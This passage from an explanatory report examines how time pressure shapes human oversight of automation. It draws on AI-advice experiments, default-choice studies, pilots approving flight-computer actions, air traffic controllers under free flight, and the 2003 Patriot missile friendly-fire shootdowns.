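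Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, compared the two sequences directly. Participants prescribed medicines to imaginary aliens by applying a page of logical rules to a list of symptoms. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Some participants saw the recommendation with the puzzle, while others answered first, then saw it and could revise their answer.

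Participants under time pressure saw a 60-second timer for each puzzle and a further 20 seconds for any revision. The timer turned red at zero and went into negative numbers, but the puzzle stayed open until they answered. The table shows results from the second experiment, with 316 participants. A second-best medicine earned half a point. Overreliance is the share of wrong or second-best recommendations that people followed.

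| Arrangement | Average score, untimed | Average score, timed | Seconds per puzzle, untimed | Seconds per puzzle, timed | Overreliance, untimed | Overreliance, timed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.66 | 0.51 | 86 | 44 | – | – |
| Advice with the puzzle | 0.77 | 0.74 | 76 | 41 | 41% | 59% |
| Advice after a first answer | 0.79 | 0.76 | 79 | 55 | 36% | 44% |

Without a timer, the order made no significant difference to score, speed or overreliance. With a timer, people who saw the advice at once became much faster and followed far more of the faulty recommendations. Their average score barely fell, because following good advice quickly also helped them avoid their own mistakes.

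In an earlier experiment, Swaroop and colleagues alternated timed and untimed blocks for the same 159 people and found no significant rise in overreliance under time pressure. Participants who had worked under a time limit kept working quickly after it was removed, much like the students who kept complying with an aid after a tight deadline had ended. This made the comparison between timed and untimed blocks less clear, and it suggests that a busy period can affect how people review a machine's output afterward.

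### Drones and essays

More recent experiments have studied the same question in decisions about using force. Salatino and colleagues had 36 cadets and officers each play a drone operator who had either 15 seconds or 4 seconds to decide whether to attack. In the morally difficult scenarios, attacking endangered civilians or infrastructure, and holding back could endanger allied troops. Participants read the details of each scenario before they saw the AI's recommendation. If they did not decide in time, the next scenario began.

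The researchers found no effect of the deadline or the AI on how often participants attacked, which was about 60% of the time in the difficult scenarios. But the attack rate cannot show whether people were following bad advice, because the total stays the same if someone launches one more unjustified attack and one fewer justified one.

Participants felt less responsible for hurried decisions. On a scale from −100 to 100, their average rating was 73.3 when they had 15 seconds to decide and 70.8 when they had 4. The AI's presence made a larger difference, lowering the average from 75.2 to 69.1. Salatino and colleagues connect the deadline's effect with overreliance on automation, but that effect is averaged over trials with and without the AI, so people may feel less responsible for any choice they had no time to consider.

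Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2026), in *The Timing Dependencies of Trust*, gave 17 people 2.5 seconds to classify objects seen from a simulated drone. One AI's advice appeared immediately, and a more accurate AI's advice appeared after a delay. When the AI was wrong, participants were right 50.2% of the time with the immediate advice and 61.1% with the delayed advice. Baker and colleagues overstate the response to the immediate advice by calling it "blind compliance". The task had two possible answers, so a person who blindly followed wrong advice would never have been right. The two AIs also differed in accuracy, so the gap cannot be attributed to timing alone.

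Baker and colleagues also simulated group decisions by combining individual responses into teams of eight. When the AI misled everyone, the teams reached 100% accuracy with delayed advice but only 74% with immediate advice. Extra reviewers help most when they make different mistakes, and advice they all see before looking for themselves can lead them to make the same one.

Early advice can still influence people's work when deadlines are longer. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, asked 393 people to read documents of uneven reliability and write an essay defending a decision. Some had a chatbot from the start, while others began alone and had it only near the end or never. People who had the chatbot from the start wrote better essays when given 10 minutes, but those who began alone tended to do better when given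 30.

The additional 20 minutes greatly improved the essays of people who began without AI but helped the others little. In an account for the University of Chicago, Claire Fu adds that participants with early access went back to the source documents less often once they were writing. Writing an essay differs greatly from giving a yes-or-no approval, but the result is a reason to doubt that reviewers will use a longer response window if they see the machine's answer first.

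### Preselected answers and two-second decisions

If hurried people keep the answer already in place, a tight deadline should make them more likely to accept an option that someone else has selected. *The Limits of Defaults* (White, Jiang and Albarracín, 2021) tested this with small charitable donations. The study is the closest laboratory evidence on systems that act when time runs out, such as software that proceeds with a preselected answer.

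In the first experiment, 122 people could donate a ten-cent bonus to a children's cancer charity, with no time limit on the decision. Half would donate unless they clicked a symbol, and the other half would donate only if they clicked it. The default made almost no difference overall, with 50% donating in the first group and 48% in the second. But defaulting to donation led to more donations among people who decided in less than 1.6 seconds and fewer among those who took longer than 3.9 seconds.

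People who decide quickly may differ in other ways from people who decide slowly, so White and colleagues controlled the decision time in two further experiments, with 119 and 222 participants. People had either 2 seconds or unlimited time to choose between two options, one of which was preselected. The donations in these experiments were imaginary. The table shows the share of people who kept the preselected option, calculated from the donation rates.

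| Experiment | Preselected option | Kept it with 2 seconds | Kept it with unlimited time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | Donate | 73% | 50% |
| Second | Do not donate | 69% | 43% |
| Third | Donate | 86% | 74% |
| Third | Do not donate | 68% | 43% |

Hurried participants kept the default more often whichever way it pointed, so the deadline did not simply make them more generous or more selfish. A simple model fits all four rows. Suppose that a share s of hurried people keep whatever is preselected, and the rest choose as they would with unlimited time. If k is the share who keep the default without a deadline, the share who keep it under the deadline is

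s + (1 − s)k.

Each row then gives a value of s between 44% and 46%. The close agreement is partly luck, since each group had only about 30 to 56 people. Even so, nearly half of the hurried choices may have reflected the default rather than a preference.

The model does not distinguish people who quickly accepted the default from people who were still deciding when time ran out. In the third experiment, decisions in the hurried groups took an average of 2.0 seconds, the full time allowed, so running out of time may have been common. The recorded choice alone is ambiguous in the same way, because the default stays selected whether people agree with it or don't respond.

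According to a University of Illinois account, the effect held across all four of the team's experiments. The fourth used a nationally representative sample of Americans, and the effect appeared even when participants did not know that their time was limited. A warning about the countdown may therefore do little to prevent it. White worries that people caught off guard "may erroneously select the default when they otherwise would not have". Albarracín suggests that defaults could save time in emergency rooms by preselecting agreement to certain treatments.

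These experiments involved ten cents and no machine whose errors people had to catch, so the percentages will not carry over to a supervisor approving a consequential action. The length of the deadline will not carry over either, because a minute may be as short for someone who has to read several pages as two seconds is for someone making a choice about a donation. White and colleagues cite two earlier studies that found no effect of decision time, but people in those studies took about 20 seconds to 5 minutes to make simple purchases.

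### Making people wait for the advice

Designers can also strengthen a person's judgement by delaying the machine's answer. In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues tested *cognitive forcing functions*, features that make people think before they can rely on an AI. One of them required people to give an initial answer before they saw the recommendation. According to Swaroop and colleagues, this reduced overreliance. The forcing functions were more helpful to people who enjoy effortful thinking, so they may be least effective for the reviewers who need them most.

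In the alien puzzles, people under time pressure who had to answer first spent 55 seconds on each puzzle instead of 41. Over 100 puzzles, about 40 of them with faulty advice, they would have worked an extra 23 minutes and followed roughly 18 of the faulty recommendations instead of 24. That is about four extra minutes for each faulty recommendation avoided, which would be little time to spend on a cancer diagnosis but far too much for a spelling correction.

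The extra time does not occur in every setting. *Who Goes First?* (2022) compared the same two sequences among people reading X-rays, and Swaroop and colleagues report that the order made no difference to how long the readers took. They also cite the study for a different drawback, that experts who have already made a diagnosis may pay less attention to the AI's, even when it is right.

Requiring users to answer before they see the AI's advice can also backfire if the deadline isn't extended. It leaves them less time to consider the advice, and Cao and colleagues found that people with less time to do so were less likely to follow the AI. Users may start rejecting advice without evaluating it, rather than accepting it too readily.

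Delaying only some decisions would take less time than delaying them all. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020) proposes giving people more time when the AI is less confident in its answer and less time when it is more confident. This depends on how well the AI's confidence predicts its errors, since a confident mistake would get the shortest review. Swaroop and colleagues suggest also taking the person into account. In their exploratory analysis of hurried participants, the half who followed faulty advice most often scored 55% on hard puzzles when the advice came with the puzzle and 70% when they had to answer before seeing it. The other half scored about the same either way, but answering first slowed them down.

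## Airline pilots and controllers asked to approve or veto machine actions

People in the experiments above had to judge whether a recommendation was right. An airline pilot who approves a machine's proposal must also predict what the machine will do next, because one approval can change several parts of the flight. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) tested how well pilots make these predictions and whether time pressure makes it harder.

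The proposals in their experiment began with air traffic control. Controllers usually give pilots instructions, known as clearances, over the radio, and the pilots repeat each one back. A *data link* instead sends the clearance as a text message to a cockpit screen, where the crew presses a key to accept or reject it. Some messages come with a "load" key, which copies the clearance into the flight management computer. This computer holds the planned route, altitudes and speeds, and guides the autopilot. Loading a clearance saves typing and prevents typing errors, but the crew no longer has to work through the details to enter them.

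### Conflicts hidden in eight descents

Thirty Boeing 757 pilots flew eight descents in a simulator while responding to clearances. Each descent contained a different conflict, which the pilot could resolve by refusing the machine's proposed action or by intervening. The researchers varied the time pressure and the display design.

In *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*, Olson and Sarter (1999) distinguish goal conflicts from implementation conflicts. In a *goal conflict*, the clearance itself is wrong because it breaks a regulation, clashes with another constraint on the flight, or cannot be followed in the aircraft's current state. In an *implementation conflict*, the clearance is acceptable, but the automation does less or more than the pilot expects or carries out the task in an undesirable way.

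A clearance telling an aircraft at 11,000 feet to "descend" to 13,000 is a goal conflict, and the pilot should query it. Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, reports that pilots were less likely to notice such a clearance when an automated system loaded it for them. They knew less about the aircraft's current altitude, so the climb that followed surprised them. Some responded late or began looking for a fault in an autopilot that was working normally.

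Olson gives a runway change as an example of an implementation conflict. When a 757 pilot selects a new runway, the flight computer deletes the altitude limits already stored for the descent. The designers assumed that a new runway often means landing in the opposite direction, which would make the old limits useless. But if the controller has only moved the aircraft to a parallel runway, the controller still expects the pilot to meet the limits, which the pilot has unknowingly agreed to delete.

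### What the pilots missed

The pilots often failed to notice the conflicts and so allowed actions they had good reason to stop. They detected significantly fewer conflicts under time pressure. They were particularly bad at detecting implementation conflicts, and were most likely to miss them when the automation did more than they expected.

Pilots at work might miss even more, since real clearances seldom contain a conflict and people miss rare targets more often than common ones. Experience on the aircraft did not reliably help either. Olson reports that pilots with 600 to 1,500 hours on the type were the least likely to detect the automation's inappropriate behaviour. He suggests that they had forgotten some of their initial training but had not yet flown enough to replace it with knowledge of their own.

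In Olson's 1999 doctoral dissertation, *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, poor detection was associated with high trust in air traffic control but low trust in the automation, so too much trust in the machine does not explain the results well. A pilot who trusts the controller may see little reason to question a clearance. The link with low trust in automation is harder to explain, but it suggests that telling pilots to be more suspicious of their equipment would not be enough.

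### Why unexpected extra actions are hard to see

Olson and Sarter attribute the missed conflicts to weak feedback from the automation and to pilots' difficulty predicting what it would do. According to Olson, pilots of highly automated aircraft have largely stopped scanning all their instruments in a regular pattern. Instead, they predict what the automation should do and check the indications that would confirm their prediction.

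This method works better when the automation does too little, because the pilot is waiting for a change that never appears. When the automation does too much, the changes the pilot expected still appear. After the runway change, a pilot who checks the runway sees the correct one on the screen, but would have to look for a change that nobody requested to find the missing altitude limits.

Nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the page they needed to detect one error still missed it. Olson blames this on a cluttered layout full of similar-looking numbers. The flight computer also shows only a small part of its information at a time, so pilots must realise that they need a particular figure and then remember which page contains it.

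Time pressure makes this worse. Olson cites a review that found that hurried people use less information, or use it more superficially, and give more weight to the sources they consider important. They also tend to stick to one strategy. In a cockpit, this could mean checking the requested change and skipping the pages where an unrequested one would appear. A pilot who does this is less able to tell acceptable clearances from unacceptable ones, so being more willing to reject clearances would mostly produce more false alarms.

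In December 1995, the crew of a 757 approaching Cali, Colombia, accepted an unexpected straight-in approach, which left them short of time. Air traffic control cleared them to fly directly to a point called Rozo. The flight computer did not act until the crew entered an instruction, but they entered "R" without checking where it led. In the computer, "R" meant a radio beacon near Bogotá, about 100 miles away, so the aircraft turned towards that beacon while descending among mountains. By Olson's account, the crew took almost a minute to realise that they were flying far off course, and the aircraft struck the terrain.

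Under management by consent, a machine acts only if the pilot approves, and does nothing if the pilot doesn't respond. The pilot may still rush and approve an action by mistake, because even if the machine can wait indefinitely, the aircraft keeps descending and the controller wants a reply.

Olson cites research in which the second pilot caught relatively few errors, because both pilots had a similar understanding of the situation and the automation. He recommends concentrating on errors at the moment the crew instructs the automation, since monitoring afterwards often fails. For the runway change, the computer could list the altitude limits it would delete and then ask for consent, so the pilot could find a deletion without first suspecting one.

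### How long crews take to answer

In *An Investigation of Flight Deck Data Link in the Terminal Area*, Martin, Dulchinos and colleagues (2013) timed ten airline crews as they approached San Francisco in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The crews took an average of 34.2 seconds to answer a data-link message and 4.0 seconds to answer a spoken one. An aircraft flying at 250 knots covers about 2.4 nautical miles in 34.2 seconds and less than a third of a mile in 4.0 seconds.

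In those 34 seconds, the crews had to notice an alert, open the message on a screen they also used for other tasks, read it according to their airline's procedure, and judge the clearance. Some crews read messages aloud, while others printed them and read them silently before discussing them. A designer who allowed 34 seconds for a decision would therefore leave crews much less time than that to think.

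Crews took longer to answer messages they could load automatically. Martin and colleagues suggest that some crews may have examined these messages more closely because the automation would act on them. However, they cite earlier research suggesting that crews are less likely to notice errors in a clearance when they load it than when they enter it by hand. Response time is therefore a poor measure of how well a crew has checked a message.

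Pilots also misread clearances on real flights. Cardosi and Lennertz (2022), in *Flightcrew Human Factors in Message Complexity and Clearance Negotiation*, analysed more than 4,000 official incident reports from oceanic and en route airspace, along with 85 reports from flight crews. In several cases, pilots read what they expected to see. Some flew to an altitude they had requested, and others treated a controller's question as permission. The most common data-link error involved conditional clearances, which tell the crew to do something only at a certain time or place.

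These reports support Olson and Sarter's explanation that expectations guide what pilots check. They cannot show how often crews make such mistakes, because they leave out most of the flights on which nothing went wrong. They also cannot separate the effect of time pressure from that of a confusing message, which the simulator experiment could do by varying the pressure.

### What pilots prefer

In *Automation Management Strategies*, Olson and Sarter also report the preferences of 206 airline pilots. The pilots strongly preferred management by consent to management by exception or full automation, most often citing control as their reason. Their preferences shifted towards management by exception when time pressure and workload were high and the task was less critical.

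This shift makes sense when the pilot is busy, because asking for consent adds another task and delays useful actions until the pilot responds. Whether management by exception is safer depends on how the pilot handles a faulty proposal.

| Pilot's response to a faulty proposal | Management by consent | Management by exception |
|---|---|---|
| Notices the fault in time | The pilot refuses, and nothing happens | The pilot vetoes it, and nothing happens |
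| Checks the proposal but misses the fault | The pilot approves, and the faulty action goes ahead | The pilot does not object, and the faulty action goes ahead |
| Has no time to look | Nothing happens | The faulty action goes ahead |

Management by consent and management by exception differ only when the pilot has no time to look at the proposal. Even then, a pilot under management by consent may approve without looking, which removes the protection that requiring approval is meant to provide. Switching arrangements does not help a pilot who checks the proposal but misses the fault, as many did in the simulator. Management by exception is reasonable for routine proposals that are usually sound and do little harm when wrong, and the surveyed pilots' preferences roughly fit this reasoning.

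Pilots' preference for an arrangement does not show that they catch more errors under it. In the same survey, 78.2% said automation had surprised them at some time. A pilot who cannot predict the automation will struggle both to give informed consent and to know when to veto.

Pilots still have a reason to want control, regardless of how accurate they are. The captain is legally responsible for the flight, and Olson argues that people should not be responsible for a system they lack the authority to direct. Pilots also need to be able to use that authority in the time available, which they may not be able to do if they have to reprogram the automation. Many of the surveyed pilots said that overriding the automation was too easy, too difficult, or both. In another study of pilots that Olson cites, more than 75% of the reported problems with overriding automation concerned reprogramming it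 rather than taking manual control.

Preferences also did not match performance in *Teammates Instead of Tools* (2022), an experiment in which people worked with drones to identify targets. Performance was better, and workload and stress were lower, at the two higher levels of autonomy than at the two lower ones. Some participants still disliked the mode that left them only a veto, and one wrote, "I [would] rather confirm first before the drone does." Stress was slightly higher with a veto than with consent. Performance was scored for the person and drone together, so a good score does not show that people were catching the drone's mistakes.

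### Controllers who step in only when necessary

Dekker and Woods studied the opposite arrangement, management by exception, in the late 1990s, when aviation planners were proposing "free flight". Under this plan, pilots would choose their own routes and keep their own distance from other aircraft, and controllers would intervene only if something went wrong.

Since no such system existed, Dekker and Woods invented incidents that might occur in one. They brought together four working controllers, a pilot and a flight dispatcher, who plans and follows flights for an airline. The participants studied the proposed rules, including mock pages from future handbooks, and worked through each incident together on a drawing of a radar display. The researchers set no strict time limit because they wanted the participants to consider as many solutions as possible.

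In one incident, two streams of traffic were crossing when an aircraft began transmitting the code for a radio failure. It had just reported starting a climb, and its altitude-reporting equipment had then failed as well. The controllers knew that its last reported altitude was 33,000 feet, but one pointed out that it might already be at 37,000. They also disagreed about whether it would land at the nearest suitable airport, continue to its home base, or fly to a point near its destination and circle there until its scheduled arrival time. One controller suggested asking the airline's dispatchers for engine data that might show whether the aircraft was climbing, but another objected that this would take a lot of coordination.

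The group then considered what to do about the other aircraft, starting with the most forceful option:

- **Take control of all incoming traffic and keep the aircraft five miles apart.** One participant said this would cause "a mad scramble", and another thought the spacing might be twice what was necessary.
- **Make every pilot announce a manoeuvre before starting it.** A controller who was already dealing with an emergency would have to listen to a flood of messages.
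- **Take control of only the leading aircraft.** The controllers could not tell what the aircraft behind them would do, and feared that mixing the two kinds of control might bring aircraft together.
- **Warn the incoming pilots about the silent aircraft.** The controllers did not know where it was going, so they could not say anything very useful.

Finally, one controller asked, "do we have to do anything?" Another suggested that the incoming pilots would have a better view of the silent aircraft on their collision-avoidance displays. But those displays rely on signals from the other aircraft, and this one's altitude reports had failed. After discussing every option they could think of, the participants left the problem to the pilots.

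### How the response window disappears

The controllers had to decide when to intervene, how many aircraft to involve and how much freedom to take from each. Dekker and Woods found that these decisions depend on one another. A controller who acts early rarely knows which aircraft the problem will affect, so must restrict many of them. This slows traffic, increases the controller's workload, and may annoy pilots who see no reason for it. A controller who waits can identify the right aircraft, but then has time to redirect only a few and must give each one detailed instructions.

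The conflict between evidence and time can be written as a simple subtraction. Let D be the moment when the aircraft will come dangerously close, C the time the controller needs to prevent it, and E the moment when the evidence is strong enough to justify acting. The usable response window is

D − C − E.

In a hypothetical case, the aircraft will meet in 8 minutes, and the silent aircraft's direction becomes clear after 6. Redirecting six aircraft at 30 seconds each makes C 3 minutes, so the controller must start by minute 5. The evidence is not good enough until minute 6, so the window is −1 minute. Redirecting only two aircraft would take 1 minute and leave a 1-minute window, but it would also produce the mixture of controlled and uncontrolled traffic that the participants feared. Acting on weaker evidence at minute 2 would leave time to redirect all six, but doing so might prove unnecessary.

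Supervisors in other industries have had the same trouble deciding whether to intervene. Dekker and Woods cite a 1976 report on newly automated steel plants, where supervisors could see little of what the process was doing. They did not know whether stepping in would disrupt the automation's own attempt to correct a fault, and they often let the fault get worse.

The air traffic study is better evidence that the dilemma exists than of how often a controller would be unable to resolve it. Six people discussed imaginary rules around a drawing, and nobody measured how quickly or accurately they would have acted. A group of experts with plenty of time can find objections to any plan, while one controller with a few minutes might choose an imperfect one. But the group could not agree even without a deadline, which suggests that more time alone would not have settled the matter. Dekker and Woods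 argue that training and experience cannot remove the dilemma. That is plausible when the evidence arrives too late, but their participants had little chance to practise, so the study cannot show how much practice would help.

Controllers may also learn the wrong lesson from experience. After intervening late and narrowly avoiding an accident, they may start to intervene earlier. But intervening early prevents them from seeing whether they needed to, so they may come to think they are being too cautious and wait longer, until the next narrow escape. Dekker and Woods based this account on conversations with practitioners, not on records of controllers' decisions over time.

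### Alarms and earlier signs of trouble

Dekker and Woods argue that using an alarm to tell the controller when to take over only shifts the decision about timing to the software. With a low threshold, the alarm sounds before anyone can tell whether the problem is serious. With a high threshold, the controller takes over a situation that is already deteriorating. In both cases, all the work passes from the machine to the controller at once when the alarm sounds.

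A fixed threshold is also the wrong test for when a controller should intervene. Dekker and Woods distinguish an *anomaly*, in which traffic departs from what people expect, from an *exception*, in which the pilots or machines responsible are not handling the anomaly well. Two aircraft on converging paths are an anomaly. If their pilots have seen each other and are already turning away, the controller doesn't need to act, but an alarm based only on distance will still sound.

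Dekker and Woods would instead have the automation continuously show how hard it is working to keep control, so that the supervisor can investigate before the automation reaches its limit. This makes E earlier in the subtraction above. It may also reduce C, because a supervisor who has followed the problem needs less time to understand it.

Olson describes an accident in which such a display might have helped. A China Airlines Boeing 747 lost power in one engine off the coast of San Francisco while flying too high to hold its altitude on the other three. As the aircraft slowed, the autopilot applied more and more force to keep the wings level, but the cockpit instruments did not show this clearly. When the crew switched the autopilot off, they were unprepared for the force they needed to apply to the controls. The aircraft fell 30,000 feet and suffered structural damage before they regained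 control.

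## Patriot missile batteries and the approval of military targets

An air-defence crew that fires at the wrong aircraft has only the missile's flight time to call it off, whereas a pilot who approves a bad clearance can often still correct the flight path. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado on the night of 22–23 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three airmen.

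Patriot's radar tracks objects in the air, and its computer classifies each one and shows it to the crew as a symbol. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator vetoes the launch. Cummings and colleagues put the time for a veto at about 15 seconds, which they consider too short to rule out a false target or check by other means whether an aircraft is friendly.

In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard. Safeguard was an American system of the 1970s for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot covers lower, more crowded airspace, where a computer has many more chances to confuse one object with another. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode.

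The Army changed its approach in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews switched to automatic mode to engage Iraqi Scud ballistic missiles because the missiles left too little time for people to direct each step. According to Hawley, the Army was overconfident after the war and relied increasingly on automatic mode. He wrote a paper in 1992 warning of the dangers. Twelve years later, a specialist who had helped investigate the shootdowns told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened".

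### A minute to judge the Tornado

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The Tornado was the second of a pair returning to an air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. It had just begun its descent, at about 17,900 feet, when the missile hit it.

The Patriot crew had been watching for ballistic missiles. Their screen showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming directly towards them. They sent an identification request, which a friendly aircraft's equipment should answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide whether to engage. They fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

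The computer classified the Tornado as a missile partly because of how the aircraft was descending. The computer's criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The inquiry board thought they should have reflected the threat from Iraq. The battery also failed to identify the Tornado as friendly, for separate reasons. The Tornado's equipment had a fault, most likely a loss of power that the cockpit did not display, so it could not answer the battery's encrypted signal. All coalition aircraft also used unencrypted codes, but nobody had loaded them into this battery.

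The crew had few other ways to check the track's identity. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and they could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board thought a wider picture of the airspace would probably have helped them recognise the track as friendly.

The Patriot crew could also have waited. According to the Ministry of Defence, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and to recognise generic threats rather than false alarms.

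It is less clear what would have happened if the crew had done nothing. The Ministry of Defence uses "autonomously" to mean that the battery was working without its usual link to headquarters, not that it chose its own targets. The summary does not give the firing mode, but it does state that the crew launched the missile, which suggests a deliberate decision. However, Cummings and colleagues report a belief that problems in the automatic mode caused Patriot's friendly-fire incidents, and Hawley also blames the Army's reliance on that mode. If the battery was in automatic mode, somebody would have had to veto the launch to save the Tornado.

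### An order to get ready

After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted a second look at each target before a launch. Hawley explains that they left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. The system could then select a target but could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready status.

On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying his F/A-18 back to an aircraft carrier from central Iraq. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports the findings of US Central Command, which ran the war. One Patriot battery reported an incoming Iraqi missile to a command centre, which also labelled the track a missile. Seconds later, a second battery, closer to the fighting, reported a missile that seemed to be heading for it. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident" that the threat was real.

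The second report may have added much less evidence than it seemed to. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software development contributes to military accidents, describes a fault that affected Patriot radars operating close together. When they followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce a false ballistic missile track. The study links these "ghost tracks" to the F/A-18 shootdown. Two batteries with the same interference can agree and both be wrong, much like the simulated teams in the drone experiment whose members had all seen the same bad advice.

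In Hawley's account, the tactical director at the command centre then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director only wanted to prepare for a launch, and either did not know or did not remember that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor's own seeker searched for a ballistic missile but found the F/A-18 instead.

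The Washington Post reports that the centre ordered the launch. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes the official wording, which is closer to Hawley's version. The centre "ordered the targeted battery to launch status", two missiles followed, and soldiers had violated the procedures for obtaining that status. The accounts still differ on what misled the operators. Central Command concluded they mistook the aircraft for a missile, while Hawley believes the launch crew may never have known they were engaging an aircraft.

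Central Command does not give the time the operators had in its published findings. It says only that the centre "had to quickly launch". An operator can also abort a Patriot missile in flight, and an Army board later decided that the director had enough evidence to do so. It recommended a reprimand, which Hawley considers unwarranted and a product of hindsight. NBC News reported that, according to White's father, the missiles destroyed the aircraft less than ten seconds after his son saw them launch. If so, the director had only those few seconds to notice and understand an unexpected launch and abort the missiles.

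| | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Firing mode | Not stated by the British inquiry | Automatic, with the launchers on standby |
| What the system showed | An anti-radiation missile approaching the battery | A ballistic missile, reported by two batteries |
| Time to decide | About one minute | No published figure |
| What the operators could have checked | The unencrypted identification code, if loaded; headquarters, by relayed radio; whether the track changed | Which firing mode the batteries were in; whether new evidence justified an abort |
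| What led to the launch | Apparently a decision by the crew | An order to ready the launchers, which set off an automatic launch |

The standby arrangement was an improvised form of management by consent. The director's consent applied only to the launcher's status, but the automation treated it as permission to fire. The 757 pilots made the same kind of mistake when they changed a runway and unknowingly deleted their altitude limits. More time would have helped the director only if someone had used it to check the firing mode.

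A Patriot battery's radar also locked on to a US Air Force F-16 during the war, and the pilot fired at the battery and damaged its radar. According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the crew had left the system running automatically while they took cover. A longer veto period would not have helped, because the crew was not at the controls.

### How much of this was due to time

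The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, identified three shortfalls behind the incidents. The encrypted identification system performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Air-defence systems did not share enough data, so a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, but most flights in this war were friendly.

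Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the 30 days. US Patriot crews made 11 engagements, nine against enemy missiles and two against friendly aircraft. The two mistaken shootdowns amount to one for every 20,500 sorties, but 18% of the engagements. When almost everything in the sky is friendly, even rare misclassifications can account for a large share of the alarms that a crew sees.

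Several changes would each have been enough to save the Tornado, so nobody can divide the blame into percentages. The British board concluded that a reply to the encrypted signal would have prevented both the misclassification and the launch. Tighter classification criteria might have done the same. In either case, the crew would have had no decision to make, so the length of the response window would not have mattered.

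Time mattered more once the wrong symbol was on the screen. The crew had a minute, but without a direct link to headquarters they could do little except watch the track. Waiting might still have been enough, because the board thought the system would probably have corrected itself if the crew had delayed. The board did not state how long the correction would have taken, so it might have taken more than a minute. The crew's training also discouraged them from using the full minute.

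*Machine Failing* argues that more experience would not have reduced the risk much, because operators would still have had too little time and information to override the system. This is convincing for the ghost track, which several people believed and nobody at the batteries could easily disprove. It seems too pessimistic for the Tornado, because an operator who had often seen false alarms might have recognised that a descending object near a friendly air base deserved another few seconds of checking.

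Crews could not spend the whole minute judging a target, because people who have been watching an automated system for hours first need time to work out what is happening. In 2004, the general in charge of Army air defence described the crews' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." According to an Army briefing cited by Government Executive, Patriot officers had also trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had "atrophied".

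A later case had a similar mixture of causes. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 from a nearby American carrier and narrowly missed another. Seck, in *Five minutes of chaos*, reports that Navy investigators blamed several mistakes made in quick succession, along with hurried training and equipment failures that went back much further. Commanders saw the danger too late to prevent the shootdown.

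Kuwait's forces shot down three American F-15s in early March 2026. Neither government had explained how it happened when New Lines Magazine published *A 'Friendly Fire' Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) that week. Anonymous officials blamed a Kuwaiti fighter jet, while others suspected a Patriot battery. Because the cause was still unclear, the early reports are not evidence about short response windows.

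### When waiting costs lives

Patriot crews have good reason to act quickly. In 1991, a Scud killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, after a timing error in Patriot's software stopped the system from intercepting it. In 2003, the batteries engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The Defense Science Board judged eight engagements successful and the ninth probably successful, and none of the missiles caused casualties or damage. Requiring crews to confirm every target at length might have saved the two aircraft but let some of those missiles through.

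Whether a crew should wait depends on how likely the threat is to be real. Let p be that probability, m the extra chance that a real missile will hit if the crew waits, and N the number of people it would kill. Let r be the chance that waiting exposes a false alarm, and A the number of people aboard the aircraft. Counting only lives, waiting is better if

(1 − p)rA > pmN.

Suppose, using invented figures, that waiting 20 more seconds raises a real missile's chance of hitting by 30 percentage points but exposes 80% of false alarms, which could save an aircraft crew of two each time. If the missile would kill four people at the battery, waiting is better unless the threat is more than about 57% likely to be real. If it would kill 28 people, as at Dhahran, firing immediately is better once that probability exceeds 16%.

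A Patriot crew cannot work out in a minute how far to trust the system's classification of a target, so the people who write the classification criteria and rules of engagement largely decide this in advance. The British board's criticisms suggest that the criteria and training made the crew that shot down the Tornado too ready to believe the symbol on its display. The criteria included missiles that Iraq was not known to have, and the training gave crews little reason to expect false alarms.

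Hawley supports near-autonomous operation against a saturation attack, in which so many ballistic missiles arrive together that people cannot assess them one by one. Operators who distrust the automation during such an attack can do harm by holding it back. He objects to using the same mode when many friendly aircraft are flying. Patriot made it difficult to match the level of automation to the situation because its automatic mode was mostly all or nothing, with few points at which an operator could influence an engagement.

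### More consent, better information and more training

After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, unless its own controllers approved the engagement. A battery that received no response from the controllers now held fire by default instead of firing. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly to get approval in time, so the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. No more missiles came, so the restriction was never tested.

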